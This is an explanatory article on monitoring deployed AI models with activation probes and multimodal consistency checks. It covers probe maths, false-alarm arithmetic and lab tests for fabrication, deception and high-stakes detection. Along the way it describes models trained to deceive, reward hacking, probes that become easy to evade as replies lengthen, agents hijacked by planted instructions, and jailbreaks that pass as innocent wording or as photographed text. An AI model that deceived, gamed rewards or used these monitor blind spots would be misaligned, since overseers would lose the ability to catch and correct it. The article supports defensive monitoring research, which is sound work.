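# Activation Probes and Multimodal Consistency Checks for Monitoring Deployed AI Models

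## What activation probes and multimodal consistency checks are

Activation probes and multimodal consistency checks are two methods for monitoring an AI model while people are using it. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes internally while handling a request and turns them into a score for a particular problem, such as help with a cyberattack or an invented citation. A multimodal consistency check works on models that accept pictures or sound as well as text. The operator gives the model the same content in two forms, such as a typed page and a photograph of that page, and checks whether the answers agree.

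Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that training too fragile to rely on alone. Their paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describes the probes that Google DeepMind built as a further defence for its Gemini models. The more familiar extra defence is a text monitor, a separate language model that reads and judges the monitored model's inputs and outputs. Running a second model of similar ability on every exchange could double the cost, which is the main reason to use probes.

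### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and a second step transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

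Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing that vector, which matters for probes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

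An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token, and most probes take it from the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at an ordinary word late in a request may contain a good deal of information about the purpose of the whole request.

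### A linear probe, worked through

The simplest probe is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the activation as its input. For each token it computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single constant. To get w · h, multiply each number in the activation by its weight and add up the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any total z into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as an estimated probability. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use exactly this formula to flag made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes them.

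Suppose an activation had only three numbers, h = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), and training had produced the weights w = (1.5, 2.0, 1.0) and the constant b = −0.4. Then w · h = 1.2 − 1.0 + 1.2 = 1.4. Adding b gives 1.0, so the score is sigmoid(1.0), or about 0.73. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold, so this token triggers an alarm at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. If the next token's activation is (0.2, 0.4, −0.9), then w · h + b is −0.2 and the score is about 0.45, which is below both thresholds. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers.

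To find the weights, developers collect examples of bad and harmless text, run them through the model, save the activations and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. This doesn't change the model itself. Getting good labels takes the most work. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet look up the names, dates and citations in the training answers on the web. A person independently labelled a sample of 50 and agreed with Claude 84% of the time. There is no fixed rule for which layer to read. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Obeso and colleagues attached their probe about 95% of the way up the same model.

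Whoever sets up the monitor also has to decide whether each alarm covers a token, a message, a conversation or a task. To score a whole message, the probe has to combine hundreds of token scores into one. An average can hide a short harmful passage in a long harmless text, while a maximum lets a single odd token trigger the alarm. McKenzie and colleagues tried six ways of combining tokens and got slightly better results from a learned weighting than from a plain average; using only the last token did consistently badly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that in training runs, probes that averaged over the response, or used only its end, became easy to evade as the responses grew longer.

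### From diagnostic tool to safety monitor

Researchers first used probes to study what models represent, not to make them safer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two 2015 papers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitting a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output.

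They also used probes for debugging. They built a 128-layer network that was deliberately too deep to train, then added a shortcut around its first half. The network then trained, and the usual measure showed no problem, but the probes showed that the first half carried no useful signal.

A safety monitor uses the same formula with a different label, such as "this user wants malware" instead of "this word is a noun", and runs on live traffic instead of a test set. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes probes as having moved from analysis to deployment and counts production misuse monitors among their uses. An older caveat, which Belinkov stressed, still applies. A successful probe shows a correlation, and the model may not use the information that the probe finds.

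Some monitors look for misuse by the user. Kramár and colleagues score prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, look for harmful help. They judge the question and answer together because attackers had told the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent on its own. McKenzie and colleagues look more broadly for any conversation in which the model's output could have serious consequences.

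Other monitors look for behaviours of the model itself, such as fabrication, deception and reward hacking. Fabrication, which Obeso and colleagues try to detect, is the easiest of these to define. Deception is harder to define. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it to be false, so a model that repeats an error it learned in training is not lying. Anyone training or testing a lie detector must therefore first establish what the model believes. Reward hacking means getting the score for a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that, on the one benchmark it covers, signs of reward hacking often appeared in the activations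 before they appeared in the output.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose people have sorted 1,100 messages into 100 bad and 1,000 harmless ones, and a probe has scored them all.

| Probe score | Bad messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 45 | 10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 35 | 40 |
| Below 0.7 | 20 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. With the threshold at 0.7, it flags 80 of the 100 bad messages, a recall of 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the false positive rate to 1% and the recall to 45%. A recall figure is nearly meaningless without the false positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

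AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe ranks bad cases above harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The messages in the table form 100,000 pairs of one bad and one harmless message. The bad message is in the higher band in 77,800 pairs, and both messages are in the same band in 20,850. Counting each tie as half a win gives 88,225, so the AUROC is about 0.88.

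A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many bad cases when its false positive rate has to be low. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, includes a probe for falsified statements with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the bad cases with the threshold set for a 2% false positive rate, and 18.9% at 1%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a service with millions of users has to use a strict one. The recall is also measured per task and the false positive rate per turn, so a long harmless task has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

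Operators set the probe's threshold using data held out from training, based on the errors they are willing to tolerate. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* sets it to give a 5% false positive rate. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted error in which the false positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. How many alarms are real also depends on how rare the bad cases are.

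### Pictures and sound as vectors

A modality is a form in which information enters or leaves a model, such as text, image, audio or video. *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a multimodal model, which has three parts. An encoder turns the picture or recording into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per patch for an image. A projector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for text. The language model then processes them in one sequence with the text tokens, using the same layers for both.

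The number of image tokens grows with resolution, and the number of audio tokens grows with duration. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), which presents a model for text, images and audio, reports a rate of 25 audio tokens per second, so a one-minute recording takes up 1,500 positions in the sequence. The layers compute an activation at each of these positions. It has the same length as a text activation, so the probe formula applies unchanged. Weights fitted on text may not work on image or audio activations, so they need to be tested there.

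A model can treat a sentence and a picture of that sentence differently even when it processes text and images in one sequence. Text and image vectors tend to occupy different regions of the shared space, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

### The basic consistency check

Suppose a table of shop sales shows that North went from 140 units last year to 155 this year, South from 90 to 130, and East from 210 to 205. The operator sends a model the table as text and asks, "Which region grew most?", then sends a picture of the same table with the same question. The right answer is South both times. If the model answers "South" to the text and "East" to the picture, it has failed the check, and at least one answer is wrong. The operator can tell this without knowing the right answer, which makes the method attractive for live use, where nobody has an answer key.

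Cross-modal consistency means giving the same answer when the same content arrives in different modalities. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) cites work that found inconsistency in text-and-image models and in "omni" models, which also take audio. For audio, the natural check would be to compare the model's answers to a spoken question and to its transcript.

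A careful check needs controls. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) first ask the model to transcribe each picture and keep only the questions whose letters and digits it reads perfectly. Otherwise a misread digit would look like a difference in reasoning. They then ask each question as text, as an image and as a mixture of both, with the model's randomness set to zero so that chance variation does not count as disagreement. Their score is the fraction of questions that get the same answer in all three forms, so 170 matches out of 200 gives 0.85. *ViTaB-A* (2026) presents each table as an image and in two text formats, markdown and JSON, which helps separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the layout.

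A model can give consistent answers across images and text and still be wrong. In *Does Table Source Matter?* (2025), the most consistent model on a table question-answering task, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, had a consistency score of 60.4% but answered only 39.1% of the questions correctly from images and 21.7% from text. Many of its consistent answers must therefore have been wrong in both formats.

### Where the monitors sit, and what an alarm sets off

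A probe has to run inside the serving engine, the software that runs the model for many users at once. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that supports two ways of doing this. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can stop the reply before the next token, or one or more tokens later in engines that process many requests together. It delays every token it checks, and the operator has to decide in advance whether the reply continues or stops if the probe hangs. An asynchronous probe reads copied activations from a queue. It adds no delay, but it can only observe and report.

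A consistency check works from outside the model, using its inputs and outputs. It requires converting the content into another modality and running the model at least once more, so each checked request takes about twice as much compute or more. It is therefore easier to check a sample of traffic, or the requests where an error would be serious, than to check everything.

When either method raises an alarm, the service can block the reply, log the case, send it to a person for review or escalate it to a better monitor. Escalation creates a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for this. A score below the lower one clears the message, a score above the upper one flags it, and a language model classifies anything in between. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, a message that scored 0.73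 would go to the language model.

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best text monitor they tried, and they considered neither good enough to act on users directly. If an alarm only triggers a further check, the operator can lower the threshold and catch far more cases. In the system Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier instead of triggering a refusal.

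A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations the model already computes. For a vector of 10,000 numbers, a linear probe adds about 10,000 multiplications per token, while a second language model would need billions. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes reduce the computation needed for monitoring by a factor of about a million, and Kramár and colleagues estimate a factor of more than 10,000 for their more elaborate probes. The conference abstract *Activation Monitoring* reports that the errors of probes and text monitors were uncorrelated, which supports running both rather than choosing between them.

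A text monitor requires less access to the model than a probe does. It needs only the words, so it works on any model, including one that a customer reaches over the internet through a company's programming interface. A probe needs the activations, which normally only the party running the model can see, and its weights fit only the model that produced its training data. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) studies the problems this causes when a developer updates the model but not the probe. An outside customer can still run a consistency check, because it requires only the ability to ask the same question twice.

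## What a probe score or a disagreement between modalities can show in principle

### Information a probe finds and information the model uses

Researchers call information decodable if a probe can extract it from a model's activations. Belinkov's caveat was that the model may not use it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) tested this on BERT, a Google language model that predicts the words of a sentence. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and deleted the direction it used from the activations. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations. Its predictions should get worse if it relies on the property. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

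| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, unedited | Property deleted | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet deleting that information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have finished using phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

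High accuracy can also come from the probe rather than the activations, because a large enough probe can learn the task from its own training data. To check a part-of-speech probe for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. On activations from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer did about as well on real tags (97.3%) but memorised many more of the random ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

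*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the remedy for this problem, and researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for position, because a probe might predict success just from how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came. The control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, and the real probes beat it by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. For a misuse probe, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels among messages on the same topic, which would show how much of the score comes from the topic alone.

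In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise control tasks for penalising memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language, and recommend the most accurate probe available. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model, so control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore a rough guide. It also does not show whether the model uses the information a probe finds, because it compares two probes and does not test the model's behaviour.

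Testing whether a model uses the information a probe detects requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change the activations and observe what the model does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary, here of 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly each affected the model's answer. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with about 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1%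 for random features.

Even the effective deletions shifted answers toward "false" whatever the facts were, and did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way. The probe shared some features with the model's decision, but most of the features the probe weighted heavily had little effect on the answer.

In multimodal models also, probe accuracy alone does not show whether intervening along a direction will have an effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were almost perfect at every layer of both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, but intervening along a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B and no significant effect in BAGEL.

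Interventions can also be unreliable. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how completely each method changed the target property and how well it left other properties unchanged. They found a trade-off between the two, and no method was reliable at every layer of BERT. Deleting a property was much less reliable than replacing it with its opposite (turning "singular" into "plural", say). Elazar and colleagues used a deletion method, so their phrase-boundary result is good evidence that a property can be decodable without being used, but weaker evidence that BERT never uses phrase boundaries.

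A probe can work as an alarm even if the activation direction it reads doesn't cause the misbehaviour, as long as its score rises when the model misbehaves. But a correlation the model doesn't depend on may disappear when the topic, the prompt or the model's training changes. The operator also can't assume that suppressing the direction the probe reads would stop the behaviour.

### When the labels fit two explanations

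Even a perfect probe can leave its designers unsure what it has learned to detect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With allies, the prescribed answer is always the true bit. A probe trained only on ally conversations therefore gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the prescribed answer, and the training data cannot show which of the two the probe has learned to detect.

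In conversations with rivals, the labels for the truth and the prescribed answer are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer. In a version of Gemma-2-9B rewarded during training for deceiving rivals, the ally-trained probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006. The truth was still recoverable from the same activations, since probes trained on ally and rival conversations together reached 1.000. Someone who took the ally-trained probe for a truth detector might miss this and conclude that the model had erased or hidden the truth.

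The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, and they may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, the experiment shows that a very low score is poor evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth. It also implies that the training data for deception probes must include cases where the true answer and the expected answer differ.

### The information ceiling

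People sometimes describe probes as revealing things that no reader of the text could know. For an observer who sees everything the model sees, that is false in principle. The argument uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Let Y be the property of interest, such as whether a request is malicious, and let A be the activation. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. Let O be everything the observer sees. If O contains the model's whole input, then A = f(O), where f is the fixed computation the model performs. If the probe runs while the model is writing, O must also include the words written so far, because the activations depend on them too.

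Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the consequence as

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

Once O is known, A has only one possible value, so learning it cannot further reduce uncertainty about Y. Equivalently, any rule h that raises alarms from activations can be turned into a rule on the text, h(f(O)), which computes the activations from the text and then applies h. The best possible text monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe.

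Suppose there are four equally likely prompts, of which the first two are malicious. The uncertainty about malice is 1 bit, and reading the text removes all of it. So does reading the activations if each prompt produces a different one. If only prompts 2 and 3 share an activation, the observer has to guess between them half the time, so the activations provide only 0.5 bits. No choice of f can provide more than 1 bit.

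Pimentel and colleagues used the same reasoning to argue that BERT's activations contain exactly as much grammatical information as the sentence itself. They had to assume that different sentences never produce identical activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) for standard language models with almost any weights that ordinary training could produce. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models, found no two prompts with identical activations, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations. Different prompts can still produce identical activations if someone gives two tokens the same starting vector, or through quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory. Apart from such cases, the activations contain the same information as the text.

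### Why a probe can still beat a text monitor

The ceiling applies to an observer with unlimited computing power who can, in effect, run the monitored model. A real text monitor is a different model with different weights, so it may fail to work out something the monitored model has already computed, including how that model tends to respond.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. In the standard theory, the coded message is just as informative as the plain one, since unlimited computation could decode it. To anyone who can't break the code it is useless. They therefore define information relative to V, the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use:

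I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error, measured as a negative log-probability, that any rule in V can achieve when predicting Y from X. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average error without X. Under this definition, computation can create usable information.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent random bits, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The two bits determine Y, but logistic regression on them predicts Y no better than chance, so the usable information is zero. Now suppose an earlier layer of the monitored model has computed the product x₁x₂. Since Y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, a linear probe that also reads this product can predict Y perfectly, and the usable information is 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the ceiling, because the extra feature only makes existing information easier to use.

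This advantage matters most when reading the text is expensive. Gao found that copying one layer's activations from a model with 7 billion parameters added no detectable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight together. Those figures exclude the small delay from running the probe itself.

A probe can also have an advantage when training data is scarce, because it starts from features the model learned from an enormous amount of text, while a classifier that starts from raw words has to learn them from the labelled examples. Gao accepts this as a possible benefit but asks for direct evidence, such as a comparison of the two at several training set sizes. A higher score on one benchmark doesn't establish it.

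The ceiling also disappears when the text monitor receives only part of the model's input. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests AlignmentCheck, a text monitor for AI agents that use tools such as email and web browsers. Attackers can hijack such an agent by planting instructions in a web page or message that it reads. AlignmentCheck receives the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the material that the tools return, which contains the planted instructions. The agent's activations do depend on that material, so a probe could add information that this monitor lacks. A probe could likewise add information to a text-only monitor when a conversation includes pictures. In both cases, the operator could also supply the missing information by giving the monitor the rest of the input.

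### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million exchanges, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Only about 8% of the alarms (90 of roughly 1,090) are correct.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. With π for the share of exchanges that are harmful, it is

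precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

When harm is rare, the false positive rate affects precision far more than recall does. In this example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. The original monitor would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half harmful, so precision on such a test is almost useless for predicting precision in live use.

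Intrusion detection has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged about 1 in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms.

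Abbasi and colleagues found the same effect in detectors of hijacked agents. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

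*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting harmful behaviour before it happens, does adjust for how rare harmful cases are, and concludes that none of its models had good enough precision and recall together for real use. It assumes that 8% of cases are harmful, which is 800 times the rate in the example above.

The same arithmetic explains why operators build cascades. Among the 1,090 exchanges that the first stage flags, 8% are harmful, compared with 0.01% of all exchanges. A second stage with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would keep 81 of the 90 real cases and about 10 of the 1,000 false ones, for a precision of 89%. This assumes that the second stage does as well on flagged exchanges as on ordinary ones, but the harmless exchanges that the first stage flagged may be harder to classify than average.

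### Repeated chances for a false alarm

If a long conversation or task gives a monitor n independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with a false positive rate of p, the probability that none of them triggers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, this comes to 23% for 5 chances, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. A rate of 0.1% per exchange becomes 4.9% over a 50-exchange conversation.

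Chances for a false alarm within a task are often not independent, since an unusual but harmless topic may trigger the probe at every step. Gao gives limits on the task's false alarm rate that hold for any pattern of dependence. The rate is p if the alarms always occur together and np, up to a maximum of 100%, if they never do. For ten chances at 5% each, the task's rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A test on separate messages can't narrow this range, however many messages it includes, so the operator has to count alarms on whole tasks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) takes this approach, defining the false alarm risk as the probability that a safe sequence triggers the monitor at any step.

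Given the upper limit, holding the false alarm rate at each step to 0.5% keeps false alarms to at most 5% of ten-step tasks, however false alarms at different steps are correlated. This requires a stricter threshold, which lowers recall at every step.

### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

To promise a low false positive rate, an operator needs enough harmless examples to set the threshold. Suppose the operator has m independent ones and uses the highest score among them as the threshold. Let α be the highest acceptable false positive rate. The threshold is too low only if all m examples missed the top α of harmless scores. Each example misses that range with probability 1 − α, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. If the operator accepts a chance δ of getting the threshold wrong, then (1 − α)ᵐ must be at most δ. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because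 log(1 − α) is negative, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% false positive rate with 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05 and the result is 58.4, so the operator needs 59 examples. A lower false positive rate at the same confidence requires many more examples.

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

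These numbers count alarm units, so if the operator counts alarms per task, ten attempts at the same task count as one example. If there are fewer examples than the formula requires, the guarantee does not hold for any threshold. In Gao's audit of four settings, the monitor abstains when this happens.

A monitor calibrated on the minimum of 59 examples may not be useful, because the threshold has to be the highest harmless score and the probe may catch very little at that level. More examples allow a lower threshold. With 372, Gao could set it at the twelfth-highest score and still guarantee 5%. The formula assumes that live traffic resembles the sample, and it does not cover recall, which the operator has to measure on harmful cases.

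### What a disagreement between modalities proves

A consistency check rests on a simpler piece of logic: when a question has exactly one right answer, two different answers can't both be right. Suppose a model answers many such questions, each once from text and once from an image. Let e_T and e_I be the error rates for text and images, and d the share of questions on which the answers differ. All the disagreements lie among the questions where one answer or the other is wrong, and those questions cannot make up more than e_T + e_I of the total. Therefore

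e_T + e_I ≥ d.

If the answers from the two modalities differ on 12% of questions, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so the worse modality has an error rate of at least 6%. The bound does not show which modality is at fault, or whether the model misread the picture or reasoned badly about it.

Nor does it put any upper limit on the errors. Suppose that for 1,000 questions the results are as follows.

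| Outcome | Questions | Do the answers differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 830 | No |
| Only the image answer wrong | 90 | Yes |
| Only the text answer wrong | 20 | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | 10 | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | 50 | No |

The answers differ on 120 questions, or 12%. The image answers are wrong on 150 questions and the text answers on 80, so the error rates add up to 23%. The extra 11 points come from questions where both answers are wrong. If w is the share where they are wrong in different ways and s the share where they are wrong in the same way, then

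e_T + e_I = d + w + 2s.

Here that is 12% + 1% + 10%. The check can't see s at all, so the 50 shared errors pass as agreement.

Shared errors are likely because, in the usual design, the same layers process both inputs. If the model learned a false fact in training, it will probably repeat it whether the question arrives as text or as a picture. A forged figure in the document will also appear in both the text and image versions.

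An alarm's usefulness depends on which answer the user receives. If the service shows users the image answer, 100 of the 120 alarms in the table are for wrong answers, and the check catches 100 of 150 errors. If it shows the text answer, only 30 of the 120 alarms are for wrong answers, and the check catches 30 of 80 errors.

Many requests don't have one right answer. Two summaries of a report can differ and both be good, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Even with factual questions, the operator needs a way to recognise that "12" and "twelve" are the same answer, and each failure to match equivalent answers adds a false disagreement.

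If refusal is the only right response to a harmful request, a disagreement between modalities shows that the model gave a wrong response in at least one of them. Suppose an operator sends a model 200 harmful requests, first as typed text and then as photographs of that text. The model complies with 20 of the typed requests. When the requests arrive as photographs, it complies with the same 20 and 30 others. A consistency check flags those 30 but misses the 20 that the model complied with both times. The check would flag nothing if the model complied with all 200 requests in both forms.

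## Laboratory tests of probes for deception, fabrication and reward hacking

To test a probe, researchers need examples of the bad behaviour and a reliable way to label them. Both are easy to get for invented facts, because models invent facts without being told to and anyone can look the facts up. Examples of deception are harder to get, because models rarely deceive spontaneously in tests. Researchers therefore instruct or train a model to lie, and the probe may learn to detect the effects of that instruction or training instead of the lie.

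### Invented names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues wanted long answers that mixed true and false details. They took LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts asking for detailed factual answers, and added about ten times as many prompts about famous people, court cases, scientific topics and citations. Five open-weight models answered the prompts. The researchers counted a detail as fabricated if Claude could not confirm it on the web.

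These labels contain many errors. When the researchers planted 904 false details in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the details they had not changed. Such errors affect both the probe's training and its test scores.

The main baseline was semantic entropy, which needs no labels. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. The researchers also tried a stronger probe that adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inserted into the model's layers. The adapters improve detection but slightly change what the model writes. The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B.

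| Method | Long answers, AUROC | Long answers, recall at 10% false positives | Short trivia, AUROC | Maths problems, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage was greatest on long answers. On short trivia with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a simple measure of uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions scored 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, regardless of how many training examples they had.

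A false positive rate of 10% is high for this task, because the probe would wrongly flag about three details in an answer with 30 genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score crossed a threshold and having it say "I don't know" instead. To reduce wrong answers meaningfully, they had to lose about half of the correct ones, and they judged the method not yet reliable enough for real use. The probe can also miss errors in which every name is real but the claimed connection between them is false.

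A probe on one model did almost as well on text that another model had written, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. The probe therefore seems to detect whether a detail fits what the probed model has learned, rather than a state specific to making things up. It is still useful for catching errors, but its accuracy is poor evidence that a model "knows" it is inventing something.

### Conversations with high stakes

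McKenzie and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to judge whether conversations were high-stakes, since this can't be looked up. They first asked it directly for high- and low-stakes messages, but certain words revealed the category. They then had it invent situations and write messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They discarded messages that GPT-4o rated as middling or was unsure about, and used a simple word-counting classifier to remove those whose category could be identified from a few words.

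On six outside datasets, which included medical notes, tool-use transcripts and prompts written to provoke harmful answers, the probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. This was about the same as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but larger prompted models, with 27 and 70 billion, did better. Adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of data where a probe would run noticeably improved its performance, and with more examples it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter monitor.

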